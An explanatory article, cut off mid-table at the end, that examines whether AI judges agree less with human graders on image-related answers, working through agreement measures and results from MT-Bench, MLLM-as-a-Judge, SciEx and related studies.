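# Why AI judges agree less with human graders when answers involve images

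## How a model's grades are compared with human grades

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the answers of other models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and most of the answers they want to assess are open-ended. A program can't check a travel essay or an explanation of inflation against a key, because neither has a single correct wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It has since spread well beyond chatbots. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) lists medicine, psychology and social science among the fields that use labels made by models.

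To check a judge, researchers have people grade a sample of the same answers and measure how closely the two sets of grades match. The match is often good for text but can be much weaker when images are involved. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested eleven multimodal judges, which receive images as well as text. The best, GPT-4V, reached a correlation of only 0.490 with human scores. Some later studies confirmed this weakness, some found it only in certain cases, and others did not find it. The studies also differ in the judge's task and the measure of agreement, and a figure such as 0.490 is hard to interpret without knowing both.

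### What a judge receives and returns

In pointwise scoring, the judge receives a question and one candidate answer and returns a score or a verdict. Chen and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), in which models graded answers to trivia questions, allowed only the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect".

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the format permits. The order of the two answers can affect the result. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped them, it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders, counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and treated all other results as ties.

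Ranking extends this to several answers at once, which the judge puts in order from best to worst. Chen and colleagues did not allow ties. They compared the judge's order with the human one by normalised Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and divides by the sequence's length. The orders ABCD and ABDC are two substitutions apart, so their distance is 2/4, or 0.5. Lower is better for this measure and for average error, but not for the others below.

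Comparing ten answers to one question in pairs takes 45 judgments, while pointwise scoring takes only ten. But pointwise scoring requires the judge to apply the scale consistently across answers, and answers that differ slightly in quality can get the same score.

Any of these formats can also include a reference answer (a correct answer for the judge to compare against) or a rubric (a written list of points the answer must meet). These additions can have a large effect even when the task involves only text. In a small test with ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could often solve the problems by itself. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then put that solution in the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

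### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of answers to which the judge and the human give the same grade. For scores, studies more often report the Pearson correlation. If $x_i$ is the human score for answer $i$, $y_i$ the judge's score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ their averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

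The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, with tied answers sharing their average rank. It suits grades whose steps may not be equal in size. For example, moving from 1 to 2 might be a bigger improvement than moving from 4 to 5.

Here are five invented scores from a judge that is always one point too generous.

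| Answer | Human | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 3 |

The judge scores every answer one point higher than the human does, so its average is 3.4 and the human's is 2.4. Each answer is therefore the same distance above or below the average for both graders. The numerator and denominator of the Pearson correlation are both 5.2, so the correlation is 1. Exact agreement is 0 because the two never give the same score. Comparing the answers in pairs also hides the judge's error, because its scores give the same result as the human's for all ten pairs, including the tie between B and E.

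Uniform generosity therefore cannot explain a low Pearson correlation. A judge with a correlation of 0.490 spreads or orders its scores differently from the humans. Nor does a high correlation mean that the scores can be taken at face value. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the average absolute error alongside the correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on answers to factual questions. Of these judges, 36 correlated with the human consensus at 0.80 or more, but only 27 also agreed with individual graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other, or more closely.

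A judge that is mediocre at grading single answers can still be useful for ranking models. Thakur and colleagues found this with Mistral 7B in their trivia experiment, where its ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. They compare such a judge to a strict teacher who marks everyone down but still puts the class in the right order.

For pairwise comparison, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the human's. Studies report accuracy with or without ties, and the two figures are easy to confuse. When ties count as a third possible verdict, random guessing scores about 33%. Excluding tied pairs leaves two verdicts, so guessing scores 50%. Accuracy without ties is higher both because guessing scores more and because the excluded pairs tend to be the close ones.

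Chance-corrected measures take the guessing baseline out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that would arise if both graders handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi share this formula and differ in $p_e$. If the human uses label $k$ with frequency $p_k$ and the judge with frequency $q_k$, then

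$$p_e^{\text{Cohen}} = \sum_k p_k q_k \qquad\qquad p_e^{\text{Scott}} = \sum_k \left(\frac{p_k+q_k}{2}\right)^2$$

Suppose a human marks 90 of 100 answers correct and the judge marks all 100 correct. They agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is also 90% here, so kappa is 0. This is a fair score because the judge didn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Scott's pi, which calculates chance agreement differently, is −0.05. Thakur and colleagues prefer pi because kappa includes each grader's leniency in the chance baseline, and differences in leniency are one of the things they want to detect. In their data, judges with more than 90% raw agreement could still give a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human total.

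On an ordered scale, plain kappa counts a 4 in place of a 5 as badly as a 1. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, usually by penalising the squared distance between the two scores. For the five invented scores, plain kappa is −0.25 and quadratic-weighted kappa is about 0.68. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using a five-level scale matched the experts' consensus exactly on 66.7% of answers and was within one level of it on 98.5%, with a weighted kappa of 0.84.

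The same judge can look mediocre or good depending on the measure of agreement. For one judge on one set of 100 health-advice responses, *Ask or Answer* (2026) reports 73% exact agreement after rounding into bins, a Scott's pi of 0.55, a Pearson correlation of 0.57 and a Spearman correlation of 0.72. Comparing a Pearson correlation for images with an accuracy figure for text would therefore be a mistake, because the figures could differ even if the images made no difference. Researchers also have no established criterion for deciding when a judge may replace human graders, as Calderon and colleagues point out.

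### The text-only baseline

Most multimodal studies use the agreement figure from MT-Bench as a reference point. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 graders, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Agreement between two types of grader, human or AI, is the probability that a randomly chosen grader of each type gives the same verdict on a random question.

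| MT-Bench, 2023 | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| First turn, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| Second turn, ties left out | 85% | 82% |
| Second turn, ties counted | 66% | 67% |

GPT-4 agreed with humans more often than humans agreed with each other, but this doesn't require superhuman judgment. If 80% of graders prefer answer A, a judge that always picks A matches a random grader 80% of the time, while two random graders match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Human disagreement also limits how often a judge can agree with graders, and this limit is called the human ceiling. For that reason, He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, recommend reporting human agreement beside the judge's.

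GPT-4 is now several generations old, but these numbers have barely changed. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026 and found accuracies between 79% and 85%, excluding ties. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the 2023 figure. The most likely reason is that MT-Bench leaves little room for improvement, since its own graders agree only about 81% of the time. On JudgeBench, whose text answers are objectively right or wrong, the same study found a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o (May 2024) and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

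Norman and colleagues also report kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and attribute the gap between kappa and accuracy to chance correction. Chance correction can't explain the whole gap, because an accuracy of 0.85 against a chance level of one third gives a kappa of about 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which their accuracy figure omits and their kappa seems to include. They tested only text and warn against extending any of their findings to multimodal judging.

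The choice of human graders matters as much as the choice of measure. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tested one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, on 1,600 news summaries that two groups had rated. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, so noise doesn't explain the gap. MT-Bench's 85% is agreement with graduate students on chat answers, so it isn't directly comparable with results from a study in which other people rated image captions.

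### Three kinds of multimodal grading

In a text-only exchange, everything the judge has to compare is in the same form. Images change that in different ways depending on where they appear.

The most studied case is a text answer about an image, such as a caption, a reading taken from a chart, or a solution to a geometry problem with a diagram. The judge has to check that the answer's claims are true of that particular image, as well as assessing the usual logic and relevance. The judging prompt in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) makes this a separate criterion, "visual faithfulness", under which the judge should penalise answers that rely on general knowledge when the question requires looking at the image, though this doesn't guarantee that the judge looks at the image itself.

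In other work, the answer is an image that a generator produced from a written request. The judge must check whether the image matches the request, such as by showing the three cups the user asked for in the right arrangement, and whether it is well made. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), the MJ-Bench benchmark for this task covers alignment with the request, safety, image quality and social bias. Some of these are matters of fact, but others are closer to taste, and we should expect human graders to differ on those too.

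A mixed answer interleaves text and pictures, as in an illustrated recipe. The text and pictures can each be fine on their own but fail together, for instance if the text says to fold in the egg whites and the picture beside it shows a finished cake. *A High-Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation* (2025) therefore scores the text content, the image content, the image quality and the fit between text and image separately. *IntReal* (2026) splits the evaluation among several models. A language model checks the text for errors and contradictions, a specialised model rates how the images look, a similarity measure detects near-identical pictures in a row, and a multimodal judge checks each new image against a visual rubric.

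A judge could be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so a result for captions says little about generated images.

### Visual grounding

Suppose a photograph shows a green bicycle against a wall, and the question is what colour the bicycle is. One answer is "The bicycle is a deep red, a classic shade that stands out against the weathered brick behind it." The other is "Green." A judge that uses the photograph will reject the first answer because the colour is wrong. A judge that relies on the text will prefer it, because it is fluent and specific and nothing in its wording shows the error.

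Visual grounding is the degree to which a verdict depends on what the image shows. None of the agreement measures above captures it directly. Imagine 100 such pairs in which the more detailed answer is correct 80 times. A judge that ignores the photographs and always picks the more detailed answer is 80% accurate. So is a judge that examines every photograph but misreads a fifth of them. Telling the two judges apart requires an experiment, such as removing the image or changing the bicycle's colour, to see whether the verdict changes.

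## The 2024 MLLM-as-a-Judge study, where the claim comes from

The claim that AI judges agree less with people on image tasks comes from MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark for multimodal large language models (MLLMs) that Chen and colleagues built in 2024. They found that the multimodal judges of the time were poor at scoring answers. These results are much weaker evidence that images were the reason, because every question in the benchmark came with an image.

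### How the benchmark works

Chen and colleagues drew on 14 existing datasets, which include photographs, charts, infographics, maths figures, AI-generated pictures and web pages. They made 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction from these, and four models answered each one, giving 17,656 answers. In one pair, the image shows a small red and black train in a park, and the instruction asks who it was built for. LLaVA, an open model, answered that it was built for children to play with. As judges, Gemini gave this answer a 5 and GPT-4V gave it a 4.

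The answers went into three separate groups, one for each grading format. The first ten datasets supplied 4,430 answers to score, 6,179 pairs to compare and 1,100 sets to rank. Six of the study's authors were the human graders. They worked independently after a tutorial and were told to ignore an answer's length and the name of the model that wrote it.

The judges received the image, the instruction and the candidate answers, but no reference answer. The scoring prompt gave a general description of each score from 1 to 5, covering relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and level of detail. Most judges wrote a short analysis before giving a verdict. LLaVA and CogVLM, another open model, could not follow that format reliably and gave only the verdict. The reported figures are averages over three runs.

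People cite two different headline figures from this study. The first version covered ten datasets, on which GPT-4V's scores had an average correlation of 0.557 with the human scores. During peer review the team added four datasets, where the average was only 0.324, which lowered the overall average to 0.490. GPT-4V's pairwise accuracy without ties was also lower on the new datasets, at 69% compared with 81% on the original ten.

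That decline may have a cause other than the images. For the four new datasets, the newer models Qwen-VL-Max and LLaVA-1.6-34B replaced LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM as sources of answers. If the new answers were closer to each other in quality, they would have been harder to tell apart regardless of the images.

### Results by format

The table gives the averages for five of the eleven judges, all of them models from 2023 or early 2024.

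| Judge | Scores: Pearson correlation | Pairs: accuracy, ties counted | Pairs: accuracy, ties left out | Rankings: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 0.636 | 0.773 | 0.361 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.304 | 0.509 | 0.615 | 0.432 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.225 | 0.384 | 0.504 | 0.597 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 0.184 | 0.460 | 0.648 | 0.501 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.170 | 0.438 | 0.644 | 0.486 |

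Guessing would give a correlation of 0 and pairwise accuracies of about 0.33 and 0.50. A random ranking of four answers would be 0.66 away from the human ranking on average. GPT-4V did much better than chance in all three formats. LLaVA-1.5-13B did barely better than chance in pairs and rankings, and the weakest judge, Qwen-VL-Chat, had a correlation of −0.014.

Chen and colleagues concluded that multimodal judges are good at pairwise comparison and poor at scoring and ranking. That is a fair summary for GPT-4V, but it overstates the pairwise performance of most of the other models, whose accuracy without ties was between 35% and 65%.

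GPT-4V's results also varied a great deal from one dataset to another:

| Dataset | Images | Pearson correlation | Pairwise accuracy, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Charts | 0.645 | 0.849 |
| TextVQA | Photographs containing text | 0.624 | 0.805 |
| MathVista | Maths figures | 0.606 | 0.801 |
| DiffusionDB | AI-generated pictures | 0.458 | 0.922 |
| MS COCO | Everyday photographs | 0.454 | 0.804 |
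| ScienceQA | Science questions | 0.383 | 0.647 |
| Mind2Web | Web pages | 0.185 | 0.699 |

For scoring, charts and maths figures are among the cases where AI judges and humans agree most. If misreading the image were the main problem, we'd expect them to be among the worst, since one misread number can reverse a verdict. My best explanation is that most questions about a chart have a definite answer, so a judge and a human can easily agree on which answers deserve a 1. On web pages, the much weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B reached 0.424, more than twice GPT-4V's figure, and it is unlikely to have done so by reading the images better.

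The two columns also rank the datasets differently. GPT-4V had its best pairwise result on AI-generated pictures, where the correlation between its scores and human scores was mediocre. On Mementos, an additional set of image sequences, its correlation was 0.361, but its pairwise accuracy without ties was 84%, higher than its average for single images. So the judging format affects agreement with human graders at least as much as the kind of image does.

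Chen and colleagues also asked human graders whether they agreed with the judges' verdicts. On the first ten datasets, the graders accepted 70% of GPT-4V's scores, 79% of its pairwise choices and 62% of its rankings. They accepted its scores most often on MS COCO (80%), where the correlation was only 0.454. High acceptance and low correlation are compatible if most answers about everyday photographs are decent. A grader may accept a 4 for an answer they would have given a 5, but when nearly all the scores are 4s and 5s, such small differences are enough to greatly weaken the correlation.

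Acceptance is a lenient test, though, because people can be persuaded. When Zheng and colleagues showed human graders of text answers a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, the graders called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

### The high-score habit

Most of the judges rarely gave a low score. Gemini, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM mostly gave scores of about 4 out of 5. Two of the Qwen judges gave 80% of answers a 4 or a 5, and almost never gave a 1 or a 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained too few examples of negative judgments, but they did not test this.

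Bunching scores together can lower a Pearson correlation, but generous scoring alone doesn't. Suppose humans give five answers the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A judge can rank the answers correctly but gives them 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Its correlation with the humans is 0.71.

Random error makes this worse. Let the judge's score be $y = a + bx + e$, where $x$ is the human score, $a$ is a constant shift, $b$ is the degree to which the judge's scores follow the human ones, and $e$ is random error. If $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the human scores and $\sigma_e$ that of the error, then

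$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

The correlation depends on $b$ but not on the shift $a$. With a human spread of 1.2 points and an error of 0.6, a judge that uses the full scale ($b = 1$) has a correlation of 0.89. A judge that compresses its scores into a quarter of the range ($b = 0.25$) has a correlation of 0.45, because the same size of error obscures most of the differences between answers.

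Pairwise comparison doesn't use a scale, so a judge that would give two answers a 4 each can still pick one over the other. For example, going from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the LLaVA-1.6 models' pairwise accuracy without ties from 56% to 65%, but raised their score correlation only from 0.160 to 0.184.

AI judges can also be too generous when grading text alone. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) describes GPT-4 as overly generous in grading summaries. In the most extreme case, it gave every summary from one system a 5 for consistency, which left no variation from which to calculate a correlation. Two small text judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored answers an average of 23 and 10 points too high, respectively. By contrast, the multimodal judge in *Judge Model for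 Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) typically scored answers 0.1 to 0.3 points below the average of three human graders.

A tendency to give high scores can't explain GPT-4V's 0.490, because GPT-4V used the whole scale and its scores were distributed much like the human ones. Part of its problem was inconsistency. It ran at a temperature of 0.9, which makes a model's output vary between runs. When Chen and colleagues repeated each judgment six times, GPT-4V gave the same score in more than half of the runs for only 61% of answers. The figure was 68% for pairwise comparisons and 42% for rankings.

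Disagreement between human graders also puts a ceiling on how well a judge's scores can correlate with theirs. If two graders' scores correlated at 0.70, even a judge that scored every answer at its true quality would reach only about 0.84 with either of them (the square root of 0.70). Chen and colleagues compared ten annotators' judgments of 50 of GPT-4's pairwise verdicts and found that the annotators mostly agreed on whether a verdict was right. But they don't report how well the annotators' scores from 1 to 5 correlated, so the ceiling for the 0.490 is unknown.

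### Taking the image away

To find out how much the judges used the images, Chen and colleagues reran part of the benchmark without them. The sample had 612 answers to score, 425 pairs and 110 rankings. Judges received only the text in one condition, and the text plus GPT-4V's detailed description of the image in the other. Neither condition required vision, so the study could include three text-only models (GPT-3.5, Mixtral and LLaMA-2) as judges.

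| Judge | Pearson, no image | Pearson, description | Pairs without ties, no image | Pairs without ties, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.299 | 0.435 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| Gemini | 0.108 | 0.120 | 0.758 | 0.785 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.223 | 0.154 | 0.644 | 0.591 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.151 | 0.054 | 0.731 | 0.543 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.126 | 0.060 | 0.537 | 0.550 |

In pairwise comparisons with ties left out, GPT-4V chose the same answer as the humans 87% of the time without seeing the image, compared with 81% when it could see the images in the first ten datasets. Seeing the images probably didn't make it a worse judge. The blind run used a smaller sample, and leaving out ties may have removed many of the pairs it could not decide. With ties counted, its accuracy was 49% blind and 68% with the images.

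Still, the text alone was often enough to identify the answer that people preferred. Some answers came from much weaker models than others, and a judge can recognize a poor answer without seeing the image. High pairwise accuracy on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge bases its decisions on the image, which is why later researchers have repeated the no-image test on the same data.

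Scoring depended more on the image. GPT-4V's correlation was 0.299 without it, 0.435 with the description and 0.557 with the image itself on the first ten datasets. The last figure comes from the larger sample, so the comparison is only approximate, but we'd expect this order from a judge that makes some use of the image.

Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that language models judge image tasks much better when given a description of the picture, but the 0.435 they cite is GPT-4V's. All three text-only judges had a lower score correlation with the description than without it, and Mixtral's pairwise accuracy dropped from 73% to 54%, close to guessing. The descriptions helped GPT-4V but seem to have distracted the weaker judges, perhaps because they made the prompt much longer.

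### Invented details and step-by-step reasoning

The human graders also checked the judges' written analyses for hallucinations, meaning claims that were false or had no basis in the image or text. Hallucinations were more common in rankings than in scores or pairwise comparisons. The team collected difficult cases in a separate set and tried to reduce the errors by having the judge reason about the image, the instruction or both before its usual analysis.

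Reasoning about the image reduced hallucinations by 49% in scoring and by 36% in both pairwise comparison and ranking. Reasoning about the instruction alone reduced them by 33% to 36%. These percentages are less precise than they look. Each is a multiple of 1/39 (49% is about 19/39), so each probably comes from just 39 cases.

With three extra reasoning steps, the judges hallucinated less but also agreed less with human graders. GPT-4V's score correlation fell from 0.557 to 0.299, and its pairwise accuracy without ties fell from 81% to 73%. Gemini's pairwise accuracy fell further, from 72% to 38%. The longer procedure ran only on a selected subset, so the choice of cases could explain some of the difference, but the decline appeared in nearly every dataset.

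Chen and colleagues think the extra steps gave the judge more chances to make mistakes. It first interpreted the image and answered the question itself, and any error there carried over into the verdict. This is plausible, though in the small maths test on text, solving the problem first made GPT-4 a better judge. Either way, removing invented details from the analysis was not enough to fix the disagreement with humans.

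### Is there a drop from text to images?

None of these experiments compares image tasks with text tasks. All 14 datasets contain images, and the no-image condition isn't a text task because its questions are still about pictures, which the judge can't see. Any drop in agreement from text to image tasks therefore has to come from comparing this study with another, which had different questions, candidate answers and graders.

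The 0.490 can't be set against the 85% agreement from MT-Bench, since one is a correlation and the other an accuracy. Comparing pairs with pairs leaves only a small gap:

| Judge and task | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text (MT-Bench, first turn, 2023) | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4V, images, first ten datasets (2024) | 68% | 81% |
| GPT-4V, images, all 14 datasets (2024) | 64% | 77% |

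With ties counted, the difference is about two points, and its direction depends on whether the four later datasets are included. Without ties, GPT-4V is four to eight points lower on images.

Some of that remaining gap could come from how the two teams handled ties. Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, which turned many close comparisons into ties and so raised their agreement figure excluding ties. Chen and colleagues averaged three runs and mention no such swap.

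The candidate answers affect agreement even more. In Zheng and colleagues' text data, agreement excluding ties ranged from 70% when the two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was much better. A slightly different mix of models could easily produce an eight-point gap.

The choice of graders, on the other hand, could be hiding part of a real drop. The graders in the image study were its authors. When Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with their own votes rather than the recruited graders' votes, agreement rose to 69% with ties and 92% without. The image results are 5 and 15 points below those figures. However, the 92% is based on only 201 author votes, and the two groups of authors may not have graded alike.

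Another early study, *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (2023), found that GPT-4V agreed with humans on 95% of pairwise judgments about image captions, where guessing would give 33%. The set included deliberately wrong captions, which probably made many of the choices easy. GPT-4V's scores had a correlation of 0.687 with human scores on the wrong captions but only 0.401 on the correct ones. The correlation for the same judge on the same task can therefore be well above or below 0.490, depending on which captions it grades.

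For scoring, there is no single text baseline to compare with, because the results for text vary so widely:

- Without a reference answer, ChatGPT's star ratings of stories had a correlation of 0.439 with human ratings across the whole dataset in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023). When the correlation was an average over individual samples, it came to exactly 0.490.
- GPT-4's correlations for summaries from four systems, on four criteria, ranged from 0.35 to 0.68 in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*.
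- The two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reached only 0.275 and 0.340.
- The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected correlations with experts from 13 studies. They ran from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

A correlation of 0.490 is low by these standards but within the range for text. The highest text correlations tend to come from easier conditions. GPT-4 reached 0.882 in *Prometheus* (2023), where each of the 45 items had its own rubric and a reference answer. GPT-4V had neither a reference answer nor a question-specific rubric.

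Two related projects provide the closest comparison between scoring text and scoring images. *Prometheus-Vision* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Prometheus design to images, again with 45 items, individual rubrics, reference answers and a judge trained for the purpose. The text judge had a correlation of 0.897 with humans. The image judge reached 0.870 on one set of questions and 0.639 on another, although the paper's introduction gives 0.786 for the latter. These numbers are very rough because each set has only 15 questions. For 15 independent items, the 95% confidence interval around 0.639 runs from about 0.19 to 0.87, so the results are compatible with either a large drop or almost none.

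I put little weight on the size of any drop in agreement calculated from these studies. A proper test needs the same judge and graders to score answers to text questions and image questions from the same source, on the same scale.

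## University exam answers: a study that found no clear drop

*SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of university exams, comes close to a proper test of whether images reduce agreement. It compares GPT-4V's grades with the lecturers' for answers to text-only and image-related questions from the same set of exams. GPT-4V agreed with the lecturers about equally well on both kinds of question. But only 33 of the questions involve images, so the study could have missed a considerable drop.

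### How SciEx works

SciEx has 154 questions from ten computer science exams at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, in English, German or both. They range from multiple choice to mathematical proofs and cover subjects such as databases, algorithms and computer graphics.

Seven models answered the questions. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4V and LLaVA received the questions' text and images, while GPT-3.5, Mixtral, Qwen and Mistral received only the text. All the answers were text. When a question required a drawing on a figure, the models had to describe the drawing in words.

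Lecturers, most of whom had designed the questions, graded the answers as they would a student's, without knowing which model had written each one. Using experts may have raised the judge's agreement with the graders, since Narayanan found that the same judge agreed with experts far more than with crowdworkers. SciEx doesn't report how closely two lecturers would agree on the same answer, so there is no human benchmark for the judge's agreement.

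Mixtral, Llama 3 and GPT-4V then served as judges. They received the question, the answer and the maximum number of points, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. Dinh and colleagues varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and how many lecturer-graded example answers it contained (zero, one or two). These examples came from the same question, another question in the same exam, or a different exam. Only GPT-4V could process images, so Mixtral and Llama 3 graded the image-related questions from the text alone. SciEx gives separate results on those questions only for GPT-4V.

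### Text-only and image-related questions

The table gives the Pearson correlation between GPT-4V's scores and the lecturers' scores on individual answers. Each score is a fraction of the points available, so all questions count equally.

| Graded examples in the prompt | Text, no reference | Text, with reference | Images, no reference | Images, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.696 | 0.677 | 0.539 |
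| One, same question | 0.605 | 0.653 | 0.640 | 0.642 |
| One, same exam | 0.679 | 0.693 | 0.661 | 0.539 |
| One, different exam | 0.616 | 0.701 | 0.611 | 0.749 |
| Two, same question | 0.672 | 0.717 | 0.613 | 0.712 |
| Two, same exam | 0.648 | 0.727 | 0.632 | 0.465 |
| Two, different exam | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.673 | 0.696 |
| Average | 0.643 | 0.695 | 0.644 | 0.620 |

Without a reference answer, the average correlations for text and images are practically identical. With one, the text average is 0.075 higher, but the image results vary so much between settings that this difference means little. The correlations range from 0.605 to 0.727 for text and from 0.465 to 0.749 for images.

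Dinh and colleagues say this result contradicts the finding of Chen and colleagues, but caution that it may not generalise because SciEx has so few image-related questions. The contradiction is also limited because Chen and colleagues had no text condition. SciEx can contradict only their low correlation for images, which came from different questions, answers and graders.

The 14 settings can't make up for the small number of questions, because GPT-4V graded the same answers each time. If the 33 image-related questions happen to be unusually easy to grade, they are easy in every row of the table.

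### How large a drop could go unnoticed

Take the simplest setting, with no examples and no reference answer, where the correlations were 0.607 for text and 0.677 for images. The Fisher transformation gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ independent observations. It converts $r$ to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The 95% interval is $z \pm 1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, converted back to the scale of $r$.

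The correlation of 0.677 for image-related questions corresponds to a $z$ of 0.824. If the 33 questions count as independent observations, the standard error of $z$ is 0.183 and the interval for the correlation runs from 0.43 to 0.83. That range includes both the text correlation of 0.607 and the 0.490 from Chen and colleagues.

But seven models answered each question, giving about 231 image-related answers. If they were all independent, the interval would be much narrower, from 0.60 to 0.74.

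Seven answers to one question are unlikely to be fully independent, because they share the same figure and marking standard, so the judge can make the same mistake on several of them. If GPT-4V misreads a network diagram, for example, it may wrongly reject every answer that reads the diagram correctly. Those rejections would all come from one misreading, so we would learn less about GPT-4V from them than from mistakes on several different diagrams.

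*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard correction for grouped questions as a "sliding scale" between counting groups and counting single items. A rough version of the same idea is to calculate an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{231}{1 + 6\rho}$$

$\rho$ is how strongly results for answers to the same question are correlated, and 6 is the number of other answers to that question. The effective sample size is all 231 answers if $\rho$ is 0, but only 33, the number of questions, if $\rho$ is 1. SciEx doesn't report $\rho$, so the middle row below is an illustration.

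| $\rho$ | Effective number of image answers | 95% interval for the image correlation | Drop the study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 231 | 0.60 to 0.74 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | about 83 | 0.54 to 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 33 | 0.43 to 0.83 | 0.48 |

The last column compares the image answers with the 847 answers to text-only questions, adjusted in the same way, and assumes a true text correlation of 0.607. In the middle row, the study would have a good chance of detecting the difference only if the image correlation were 0.34 or lower. Even if every answer were independent, the study would miss a true drop of 0.10 about half the time.

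Observed agreement was higher with images, which makes a very large drop unlikely. But if $\rho$ is 1, the data are still compatible with a true drop of about 0.21.

These calculations may also be too optimistic. Questions from one exam share a course and graders, so they aren't fully independent either, and there are only ten exams. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that corrections for grouping tend to understate uncertainty when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues more broadly against relying on standard large-sample intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points.

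### Were the image-related answers easier to grade?

The choice of candidate answers, like chance, could have hidden a drop. Four of the seven models received no images. They wrote roughly 132 of the 231 image-related answers and did badly on these questions. A judge can often recognize such poor answers without looking closely at the figure, and a mixture of very poor and decent answers tends to raise a correlation.

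GPT-4V's grading of different models' answers, with text and image questions combined, gives some support to this explanation. Its scores had a correlation of 0.812 with the lecturers' scores on answers from LLaVA, the weakest model, but only 0.482 on answers from Claude, the strongest. However, the correlation did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. Dinh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V graded Claude's answers less well because Claude was better at the exams than GPT-4V itself.

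Some of the images may also have been unnecessary for grading. One question asks how two ways of representing a sentence as a vector differ, and includes a diagram only as "supplementary information". A judge with knowledge of the subject could grade the answer without the diagram. The benchmark doesn't separate such questions from those that depend on an image, so good agreement on the 33 questions doesn't show that GPT-4V interpreted the images well.

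A later physics study found higher agreement on an image task than on text. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges from late 2025 with human markers at Durham University. The judges had no reference solutions for any of the tasks below.

| Judge | Exam questions (text) | Essays (text) | Scientific plots (images) |
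|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.646 | 0.109 | 0.838 |
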